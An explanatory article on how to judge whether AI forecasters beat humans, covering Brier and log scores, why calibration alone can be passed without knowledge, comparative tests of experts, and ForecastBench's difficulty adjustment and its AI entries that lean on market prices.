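# Judging superhuman forecasters by trading against human consensus instead of by calibration scores

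## What does it mean for an AI to forecast better than people?

A probability forecast is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that a forecaster gives an event before knowing its outcome. For example, an AI system might give a 70% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, will cut interest rates at its next meeting. On a prediction market, where people bet money on such events, the price might imply a 50% chance. Once the Fed announces its decision, one forecast will be closer to the outcome than the other. That won't show whether the AI is the better forecaster, because a single outcome is weak evidence and because "better than people" has several meanings.

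The market's 50% comes from the 50-cent price of a contract that pays $1 if the Fed cuts rates and nothing if it does not. Traders who think a cut is 70% likely expect the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so they have a reason to buy it at 50 cents, which pushes the price up. Those who think a cut is 40% likely have a reason to sell, which pushes the price down. The price settles somewhere between traders' beliefs, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) showed in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that it is close to their average belief for most plausible attitudes to risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, is more cautious, saying that the price "may offer informational value" about the probability.

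### Scoring the two forecasts

A question resolves when its outcome becomes official, which here happens with the Fed's announcement. Anyone can then score the forecasts, and two scores are standard. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It is usually averaged over many questions, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

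| | The Fed cuts | The Fed does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, AI at 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Brier score, market at 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Log score, AI at 70% | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 |
| Log score, market at 50% | ln 0.5 = −0.69 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

The AI wins on both scores if the Fed cuts and loses on both, by a larger margin, if it does not. Even if the market's 50% was exactly right, the AI would come out ahead half the time, and even if the AI's 70% was exactly right, it would come out behind three times in ten. A cut favours the AI's forecast only slightly, because it is 1.4 times as likely under that forecast as under the market's (0.7 divided by 0.5). The natural logarithm of 1.4 is 0.34, which is also the AI's lead in log score if the Fed cuts. A lead in total log score over many questions therefore measures how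 strongly the outcomes favour one set of forecasts over the other.

Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by stating its true belief. For the Brier score the algebra is short. Let *p* be the real chance of the event and *f* the forecast. The expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The term on the right is the squared distance between the forecast and the real chance, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A rule that used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration, because a forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would expect an error of 0.42 from forecasting 70% but only 0.30 from forecasting 100%.

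The term on the left, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. It is practically zero for tomorrow's sunrise, where everybody scores well, and 0.25 for a fair coin, where that is the best score anyone can expect. Scores therefore depend on how hard the questions are, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a widely read blog post of July 2026, dismisses claims of the form "it gets 85% of questions right". When two forecasters answer the same questions at the same time, the left-hand term is identical for both and drops out of the difference between their scores. In the Fed example, the AI should expect a score of 0.21 against the market's 0.25 if the real chance is 70%, and 0.29 against 0.25 if it is 50%. The two break even at 60%.

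Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about 30% happen. Because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, we can't tell from one Fed meeting whether an AI's 70% was calibrated, though a hundred events to which it gave 70% would be informative. Checking calibration requires only the AI's own forecasts and their outcomes. Showing that the AI is better than people also requires a human consensus probability to compare with the AI's, such as a market price, a crowd average or the combined forecast of a selected panel.

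### Better than which people?

The lowest bar is the average person. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes the scale used by ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and always being certain and right scores 100. Ordinary human forecasts average 62.8, while the typical superforecaster, someone the firm Good Judgment selected for past accuracy, scores 68.9. An AI that scored 65 would therefore beat the public but not the experts, and Harford points out that even the experts are much closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

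A crowd's average forecast is mathematically harder to beat than its average member. Suppose three people put the chance of a Fed cut at 40%, 60% and 80%, and the Fed cuts. Their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.187. Their average forecast of 60% scores better, at 0.16. The difference equals the variance of the three forecasts whether or not the Fed cuts, so the crowd beats its average member whenever its members disagree. An AI at 58% would score 0.176, better than the average member and worse than the crowd. AI developers often measure themselves against the Community Prediction, an aggregate of this kind published by the forecasting website Metaculus.

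A live market price is also a sort of crowd average, weighted toward people with more money to stake. The price moves until the question resolves, so a fair comparison uses the price at the time the AI made its forecast. Comparing a forecast made on Monday morning with the previous week's price would give the AI the advantage of an extra week of news.

An AI can also be compared with the best individual forecasters, or with teams of them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses the difference. The firm sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but its point is fair. The human baseline on ForecastBench comes from superforecasters who worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in a randomised trial teams consistently did better than individuals. An AI could therefore match superforecasters working alone and still lose to the same people when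 they discuss their forecasts in teams. Metaculus has its own selected group, the Pros, who are not the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters, so a result against one group does not carry over to the other.

Whether AI forecasts better than people can depend on whether teams or individuals are compared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest in which a pooled team of the ten best bots finished almost level with a team of ten Pros, but four of those Pros, ranked as individuals, beat every individual bot.

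The same tournament result can make an AI look better or worse than most forecasters, depending on which forecasters it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that one bot placed 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%, in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Most of the 1,130 had skipped at least a quarter of the questions, so the bot could outrank them largely by answering more.

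### Accuracy, information and profit

Even once the human side of the comparison is fixed, "better" can mean any of three things. The AI may be more accurate, meaning that its probabilities are closer to the truth and (*f* − *p*)² is smaller for the AI on average. It may have information that the consensus lacks, so that combining its forecast with the human one predicts better than either alone. Or it may be able to make money from what it knows. A real forecaster can meet one of these standards and fail another, although an ideal forecaster would meet all three.

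An AI can have information that traders lack and still be a worse forecaster than the market. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and there are two independent clues to the answer. The traders see only a clue that is right 80% of the time, so the price is always 80 cents or 20 cents. The AI sees only a weaker clue, right two times in three, so its forecast is always 67% or 33%. The market is more accurate, with an expected Brier score of 0.16 against the AI's 0.22. But a person who combines the price with the AI's forecast will put the chance of yes at 89% when both clues point to yes, and at 67% when the traders' clue points to yes and the AI's to no. That person's expected score is 0.148, which is better than the market's.

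Whether this AI makes money depends on how it bets. Suppose the price is 80 cents. If the AI bets on its own estimate alone, it always sells, because both of its possible estimates, 67% and 33%, are below 80%. It then gains 13 cents on average when the clues disagree and loses 9 cents when they agree. The clues agree more often, so over many bets the gains and losses cancel exactly. If the AI first combines the same clue with the price, it buys when the clues agree and sells when they disagree, and earns about 11 cents a contract before fees.

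A forecaster can also be more accurate than the market without any new information about the events. Suppose that contracts priced at 5 cents pay out only 3% of the time. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show how traders with a high tolerance for risk can cause this kind of mispricing, in which long shots win less often than their prices suggest. A program that forecasts 3% whenever the price is 5 cents is then more accurate than the market, while a program that copies the price only matches it. Good Judgment suspects that some highly ranked AI systems rely on market prices in a similar way.

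Profit depends on things that have little to do with accuracy, such as fees. According to CME Group's customer guide, *Start trading Prediction Markets*, traders pay fees whether they win or lose, so an AI that correctly estimates a 52% chance when the price is 50 cents earns nothing on average once the fee reaches 2 cents. Profit can also overstate accuracy, because traders choose which questions to bet on, while tournament contestants usually cannot. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the bots' profits owe a good deal to speed and stamina. A skilled person may need hours to find a mispriced market and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can work through hundreds of markets a week. Such an AI could make a lot of money and still forecast less accurately than the market on a randomly chosen question.

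### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Until recently, the best people forecast better than AI by most definitions, so the choice of definition hardly mattered. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that the models had come close, but warned that tournament standings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

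Other reports make stronger claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July. The same month, Astral Codex Ten relayed a founder's report that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, an American prediction market. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. Less than two weeks later, Wilson published the Metaculus result, in which the Pros' team still led, but by a margin that luck could easily explain. These reports conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different human opponents and the $2 million report is about profit instead of accuracy.

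The answer also matters to a wider argument about AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that most of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that people are already near the limit. If so, the *p*(1 − *p*) term in the formula above makes up nearly all of a good human forecaster's Brier score, and an AI could improve on that score very little, however capable it became. Astral Codex Ten found no decisive refutation of their view and expects the record of the next two years to settle the question.

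## Why can good calibration not settle the matter?

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the questions in a tournament resolve yes, an AI that answers 30% to every question will be calibrated, even if it has not read any of them.

### How people measure calibration

Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that the definition of calibration is no use when every forecast is a different number. Testers therefore usually sort forecasts into bins, such as one for all forecasts between 65% and 75%. In each bin, they compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

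Suppose an AI makes 60 forecasts of about 70%, and 36 of those events happen. It makes another 40 forecasts of about 20%, and 8 of those happen. The gaps are 10 percentage points and zero, so the ECE is 6 points, or 0.06.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the width of the bins. In a wide bin, errors can cancel. An AI that forecasts 66% when the chance is 74%, and 74% when it is 66%, can appear perfectly calibrated if both forecasts fall in the same bin. Narrow bins hold fewer forecasts, so luck affects the result more. Even with 100 events that each have a real 70% chance, the share that happen has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A small difference in ECE between two forecasters is therefore weak evidence even about which one is better calibrated.

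### What else goes into a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Let *f* be the forecast in a bin, *o* the share of that bin's events that happened, and *m* the share of all events that happened. Reliability is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all forecasts. It is a squared version of the ECE, so a low value is good despite the name. Uncertainty is *m*(1 − *m*), the score a forecaster would get by answering *m* to every question. It depends only on the questions.

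"Resolution" here is the average of (*o* − *m*)², which is large when the forecaster's bins separate events that mostly happen from events that mostly don't. "Discrimination" is a less confusing name for it, because "resolution" can also mean the moment a question resolves.

Suppose half of a large set of events each have a 55% chance of happening and the other half each have a 5% chance, so that 30% happen overall. Forecaster A can't tell the two kinds apart and always says 30%. Forecaster B can tell them apart but overestimates the likelier kind, saying 65% for those events and 5% for the others.

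| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | always 30% | 65% or 5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.005 |
| Discrimination (Murphy's "resolution") | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1525 |

Half of B's forecasts are 10 points too high, which worsens B's score by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. But the events in B's two bins happen 55% and 5% of the time, each 25 points from the overall rate of 30%, and that improves B's score by 0.25² = 0.0625. B is a much better forecaster than A, but a calibration test would rank A first.

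Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions in real AI forecasts. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search tools or other context. They compared Anthropic's Claude Opus on questions that resolved by the end of 2024, some of which it may have seen in training, and questions that resolved from the end of June 2025. On the later questions, Opus was better calibrated (its reliability term fell from 0.023 to 0.012) but worse at telling events apart (its discrimination fell from 0.048 to 0.034). The loss in discrimination outweighed the gain in calibration, but the Brier score still improved, from 0.207 to 0.193, because the uncertainty term was lower for the later questions.

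### Miscalibration is often easy to repair

B's exaggeration does matter to anyone who acts on the forecasts. Suppose a shop can pay $60 to avoid a $100 loss that B considers 65% likely. Paying looks worthwhile, but the real chance is 55%, so the shop spends $60 to avoid an average loss of $55. Poor calibration also endangers a bettor who stakes more when a forecast is further from the price, because exaggerated forecasts make the bets too large.

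However, anyone with B's record can correct its forecasts by reading each 65% as 55%. B's Brier score then drops by exactly the reliability term, to 0.1475. Nobody can improve A's forecasts this way, because replacing 30% with another number still gives every event the same forecast.

That correction uses hindsight, but Foster and Hart (2022) proved in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can make nearly the same correction in real time. Whenever B would say 65%, the new forecaster announces the share of B's earlier 65% events that happened. Over a long record, this lowers the Brier score by the full reliability term, apart from an error that shrinks toward zero, even if the events follow no stable pattern. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the new forecaster as gaining calibration "without sacrificing its expertise".

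AI developers often use a simpler correction called Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust new forecasts. *Automated Oracle*, a survey of AI forecasting systems, notes that this works only if the model's errors are consistent from one question to the next. Early studies found errors in different directions. In one, models rarely gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%. In another, their forecasts averaged 57% when only 45% of the events happened. Training can also improve calibration. One group cut a model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.173 to 0.060 on a synthetic set of questions by using the log score as the training reward.

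The same correction works on human forecasts, as in the earlier example of a program that forecasts 3% whenever the market price is 5 cents. Correcting every price in this way improves on the market's Brier score by about the market's reliability term, so an AI whose lead over the market is no larger than that may have no more information about the events than traders do.

### Passing the test with no knowledge at all

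Forecaster A had to know that 30% of the events happen, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster doesn't need even that. Using only past forecasts, past outcomes and random numbers, it can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

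The forecaster needs the random numbers because an opponent who controls the weather could otherwise work out each forecast in advance. The opponent could then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time, leaving the forecaster badly miscalibrated. Choosing partly at random avoids this, because the opponent has to set the weather knowing only how likely each forecast is.

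Hart's proof treats the problem as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster may announce only certain probabilities, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it would have a good reply, whatever that strategy was. Each day it could work out the chance of rain and announce the nearest allowed probability, and over many days the frequencies would match the forecasts to within the rounding error.

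Having a good reply to each strategy does not generally mean that a single reply is good against all of them. Hart's analogy is that every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. In a finite game where both players can randomise, however, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, makes the inference valid. A single forecasting strategy is therefore calibrated against every possible sequence of weather. Hart also shows that *N*³ days are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 1/*N*, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million for an error of 1 percentage point.

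The minimax proof doesn't provide the strategy, but Foster and Hart describe some of the known procedures as extremely simple. One of them, forecast hedging, works roughly as follows. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when the forecast was 40%, and on fewer than 50% of the days when it was 50%. The forecaster picks one of those two numbers at random. Rain would make the record at 40% worse and the record at 50% better, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

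This procedure needs a steady supply of outcomes, which a tournament with slow questions may not provide. On real question sets, a forecaster can achieve calibration more easily by giving every question the same probability, as the 30% forecaster does. Li and colleagues used a baseline that forecast, for every question in a period, the share of that period's questions that resolved yes. This guaranteed calibration, but only with hindsight. On the later questions, the baseline's Brier score was 0.216, better than the 0.234 of Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest language model they tested.

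A calibration test does somewhat limit forecasters who know the true chances. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that they can blur their knowledge and still pass, but can't exaggerate it. Someone who knew that the chances were 55% and 5% could pass by always saying 30%, but not by saying 65%. So we can't tell from calibration alone whether forecaster A is ignorant or hiding what it knows.

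Stricter tests of a single forecaster don't solve the problem. A tester could check calibration separately on odd and even days, or after every two days of rain, but Foster and Vohra's survey describes procedures that pass endless lists of such checks without any knowledge of the weather. More generally, the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true chances, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can pass it just as reliably.

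A tester who doesn't know the true chances also can't tell where to set a pass mark on the Brier or log score, because the best achievable score depends on those chances. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone.

Some tests do defeat ignorant forecasters, though none is very practical. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, note that these tests must use predictions that depend on data nobody has yet observed. In effect, the tester asks what the forecaster would say if events went differently. This is easier with an AI than with a person, because its developers can run it on invented histories. But such a test can still take an extremely long time to catch an ignorant forecaster.

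### Setting two forecasters against each other

Comparing two forecasters avoids much of this problem. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposed a cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. For example, it collects all the periods in which one forecaster said 40% and the other 30%. The event can't have happened in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster must fail the test.

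Forecaster A, who passed the ordinary test, fails this one. When A says 30%, the event happens 5% of the time if B says 5%, and 55% of the time if B says 65%, so A is wrong in both groups. B also fails, but only because B exaggerates in the second group, and would pass if the 65% forecasts were corrected to 55%.

Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster that knows the true chances passes the test with probability one, whatever its rivals do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside it fails, except when the true process belongs to a "small" set. "Small" is a technical term from topology here, and such processes aren't necessarily improbable in practice.

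Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, instead compared how likely the observed outcomes were under each set of forecasts, which is the same as comparing total log scores. In the example, B's lead over A averages 0.157 per event. After 30 events the average total lead is 4.7, which corresponds to outcomes about 110 times as likely under B's forecasts as under A's. They showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true chances, this kind of test can identify which one, to any desired precision, within a fixed number of forecasts. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, add the qualification that the test may instead find that the ignorant forecaster's predictions were close to the informed one's.

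Comparing a forecaster with a rival can reveal ignorance that testing the forecaster alone can miss. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a climate is wet or dry. A lone forecaster who doesn't know the result can forecast from the average of the two climates, and a tester who doesn't know it either has no grounds for complaint. But if a rival knows the result, the averaged forecasts look vague by comparison, and the outcomes will fit the rival's forecasts better.

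These theorems support judging an AI against people instead of by its calibration alone, but their conditions are demanding:

- **Somebody has to know the true chances.** No AI or human panel does. If neither forecaster is informed, both can sometimes pass. Sandroni and Olszewski (2009), in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, deal with this case, and Foster and Vohra summarise the result: ignorant forecasters can independently produce forecasts that pass a test designed to find the one who knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test that almost never lets two ignorant forecasters pass together, but it also fails some forecasters who do know the true chances.
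- **The forecasters have to disagree.** An AI that copies the market price will tie with the market however long the test runs.
- **They have to forecast at the same time.** In Feinberg and Stewart's set-up, each sees the other's forecast only afterwards. Market prices are public, so an AI may have seen the human forecast before making its own.
- **Outcomes have to arrive in order.** In the theorems, each event is settled before the next forecast. Tournament questions overlap, and one piece of news can decide several of them.

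A forecaster can also win a comparison and still be wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin, where one forecaster puts the chance of heads at 60% and another at 10%. Both are wrong, but a sensible test should eventually favour the one who says 60%. Similarly, an AI could beat every human panel while its forecasts are still far from the true probabilities.

If an AI had no worthwhile rival, a tester might have to go back to examining it alone. Stewart showed that a tester can do this if they start with beliefs about how the events come about and accept a small risk of failing a true expert.

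### Why a raw Brier score is not enough either

Unlike calibration, the Brier score rewards discrimination, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. Comparing an AI's published score with a human one is therefore not enough to show which forecasts better. An expert who knows the exact chances scores 0.25 on fair coin tosses, which is worse than the 0.0475 an ignorant forecaster gets by saying 5% every time on questions of which 5% resolve yes.

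Changing the scale doesn't help. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, explains that ForecastBench reports accuracy on a 0-to-100 scale, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). By this formula, the expert would score 50 and the ignorant forecaster 78, well above the 70.6 that Kučinskas and colleagues reported for superforecasters. ForecastBench avoids such absurd comparisons by adjusting its scores for difficulty.

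The mix of questions can affect a score more than the choice of AI. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.205 on sports questions and 0.102 on the later geopolitical questions, though there were only 34 of those. The largest difference they measured between two Claude models on the same questions was 0.009. *Automated Oracle* describes a more extreme case. PaLM 2, an older Google model, scored 0.050 on questions that resolved no and 0.341 on those that resolved yes, mostly because it tended to guess "probably not". If those averages held, the model would score 0.079 on a set where a tenth of the questions resolve yes, and 0.196 where half do.

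The best remedy is to compare forecasters question by question on the same set of questions. Scored separately, Claude Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.6 were hard to tell apart, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.173 to 0.193 and 0.181 to 0.203. When Li and colleagues took the difference between their scores on each question, the older model scored better by 0.009, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017. They didn't compare the models with Polymarket's own prices, so we can't tell from their results whether either model forecast better than the traders.

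## What does a score relative to the human forecast measure?

The simplest way to compare an AI with a market is to score both on the same questions and take the difference. The score gap is the human forecast's Brier score minus the AI's, so it is positive when the AI is more accurate. The Brier skill score is instead one minus the ratio of the AI's Brier score to a reference forecast's. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one that matches the reference, and negative for one that does worse.

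A skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, autumn 2025) reported Brier scores on ForecastBench of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best AI on the leaderboard at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters. GPT-4.5's skill score was 0.60 relative to always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, but −0.25 relative to the superforecasters. The ratio can also exaggerate small differences on easy questions. If a market scores 0.01 and an AI scores 0.02, both have forecast very well, but the AI's skill score is −1.

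### Subtracting the market's score does not change the ranking

A leaderboard of score gaps might seem a good way to find the AIs that know something the market doesn't. But if all the AIs answer the same questions, it lists them in exactly the same order as an ordinary Brier leaderboard. Let *M* be the market's average Brier score on those questions, and let *A* and *B* be the scores of two AIs. Their score gaps are *M* − *A* and *M* − *B*, and the difference between the gaps is

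(*M* − *A*) − (*M* − *B*) = *B* − *A*.

The market's score cancels, so the AI with the lower Brier score always has the larger gap. Skill scores give the same order, because 1 − *A*/*M* is larger than 1 − *B*/*M* exactly when *A* is smaller than *B*. Replacing the market with any other reference, even random numbers, would not change the order.

Subtracting the market's score moves the zero point so that it separates the AIs that beat the market from those that don't. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, gives an example from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. Market prices had a Brier score of 0.069, while the best of 130 AI entries scored 0.100, so every AI had a negative gap. Of the top 15 entries, 14 had the market price in their prompts, including the first, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Someone who looked only at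 the ranking might have credited GPT-4o with the most insight beyond the market, even though it would have scored better by repeating the price.

The proof applies only when everyone answers the same questions. When they don't, subtracting the market's score can change the ranking, and often should, because it gives forecasters less credit for easy questions. In the same round, 23 superforecasters answered different sets of market questions, and their ranking by score gap had a correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking by Brier score. ForecastBench needs such an adjustment because its superforecasters and its newer AI systems have answered different questions.

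### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench asks 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, conflict statistics and Wikipedia pages. The overall score weights the two halves equally. About 40 superforecasters answered questions from a single round, in July 2024.

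For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty with a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, but other AI models had answered some of GPT-4.5's questions and some of the superforecasters'. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters can be compared through those models, much as two football teams can be compared through their results against common opponents. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking becomes less certain as the overlap shrinks.

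For market questions the adjustment is simpler, because the difficulty of a question is just the market's Brier score on the day forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that analyses the benchmark's code and data, shows how this works for the superforecasters. On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, their median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so they led by 0.0173. ForecastBench subtracts that lead from the market's average score on all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The result, 0.0596, estimates what the superforecasters would have scored on all of those questions.

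ForecastBench then converts the adjusted score to the Brier Index, a 0-to-100 scale, which gives (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6. As Kučinskas and colleagues explain, a forecaster would also get 75.6 by assigning a probability of 75.6% to every event that happened and 24.4% to every event that did not. A score of 75.6 does not mean that the superforecasters got 75.6% of questions right.

Kučinskas and colleagues originally called the index strictly proper, but withdrew that claim in March 2026 after readers spotted the mistake. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so it rewards exaggerated forecasts. The problem nearly disappears with as few as ten independent questions. It doesn't affect the rankings, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before applying the formula.

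A more practical problem is that a forecaster's index changes over time even if they make no new forecasts. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market was still 0.0173. The index fell because the pool of resolved questions had changed, and the market's average Brier score on that pool had risen by 37%. Comparing the best AI's August index of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April index would therefore wrongly put the superforecasters ahead.

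### A high score can come from copying the price

Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, human and AI, can see the market price from about ten days before the deadline, so an AI can repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. This copying was enough to make it the top AI on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues, who reported the copying, concluded that it is little evidence of a model's abilities.

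The institute also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus used these runs to measure how much the price helps, and calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
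| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The price shown to forecasters, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did hardly better than always answering 50%. With it, they improved by about 16 points but still fell short of the 70.93 they would have scored by copying the price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) also found a model scoring worse than the price it was given, in ForecastBench's original results. The best AI overall had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions, compared with 0.096 for the price in its prompt (lower is better).

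Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market. If all of them were truly as accurate as the market, about 13 would still appear significantly better by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate.

The post describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were "handed", but the test uses the price on the due date, which was about ten days newer. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the newer one scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the older price would therefore trail the newer one by about 0.008, and might be among the 442 without being any worse than the price it saw. Still, an AI with web access could have looked up the newer price.

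The institute's posts confirm the scoring rule, the age of the prices and the GPT-4.5 figures. Dominus calculated the count of 442 and the copying score of 70.93 from the institute's public data.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market convincingly. Cassi's lead was 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Both leads were statistically significant before the correction for multiple tests. Dominus argues that these two need no correction, because other people had already singled them out.

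That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for ranking high on the same leaderboard. When hundreds of entries compete, the top one has usually benefited from luck as well as skill. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly said that with enough AI attempts "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

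### Have AI systems matched the superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the highest-ranked of these, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information and filters the results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability. The system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

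Two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally accurate. The institute's *p*-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a difference at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. But a test with too little data can give a high *p*-value even when one side is clearly better. On market questions, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is only 0.0220 − 0.0173 = 0.0047, while the 95% interval for each one's lead over the market is about 0.034 wide. A real advantage for either side could easily go undetected in this data.

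The institute acknowledged these limits, saying that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority, that they could change as more questions resolved, and that extrapolating from the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable over time. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and includes systems that have not yet completed the 50-day wait for a full ranking. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen back below the superforecasters. In July, 17 submissions ranked above them on that leaderboard, which is harder to attribute to luck but still does not measure performance on market questions.

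Good Judgment replied that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI with human forecasts from July 2024. The age of those forecasts matters less on market questions, because the adjustment compares every forecaster with the market price at the time. But this comparison works only if a given lead over the market was equally hard to achieve in both periods.

Dominus checked one way that assumption could fail. The average forecaster does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, and the superforecasters had more such questions than the AI systems did. But this pattern is weaker among strong forecasters, and correcting for it only raised the superforecasters' lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The correction can't show whether market prices have become harder to beat since 2024, which would make Cassi's lead more impressive than it looks.

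The objection is stronger for dataset questions. Good Judgment points out that AI developers now know where these questions come from and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time, under severe time pressure. An average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, though the firm normally assigns at least 16.

Other features of the comparison favour the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post objected that it compared the superforecasters' median with a single AI model, which gave the humans the advantage of a crowd. This matters less for Cassi's system, which already combines several models.

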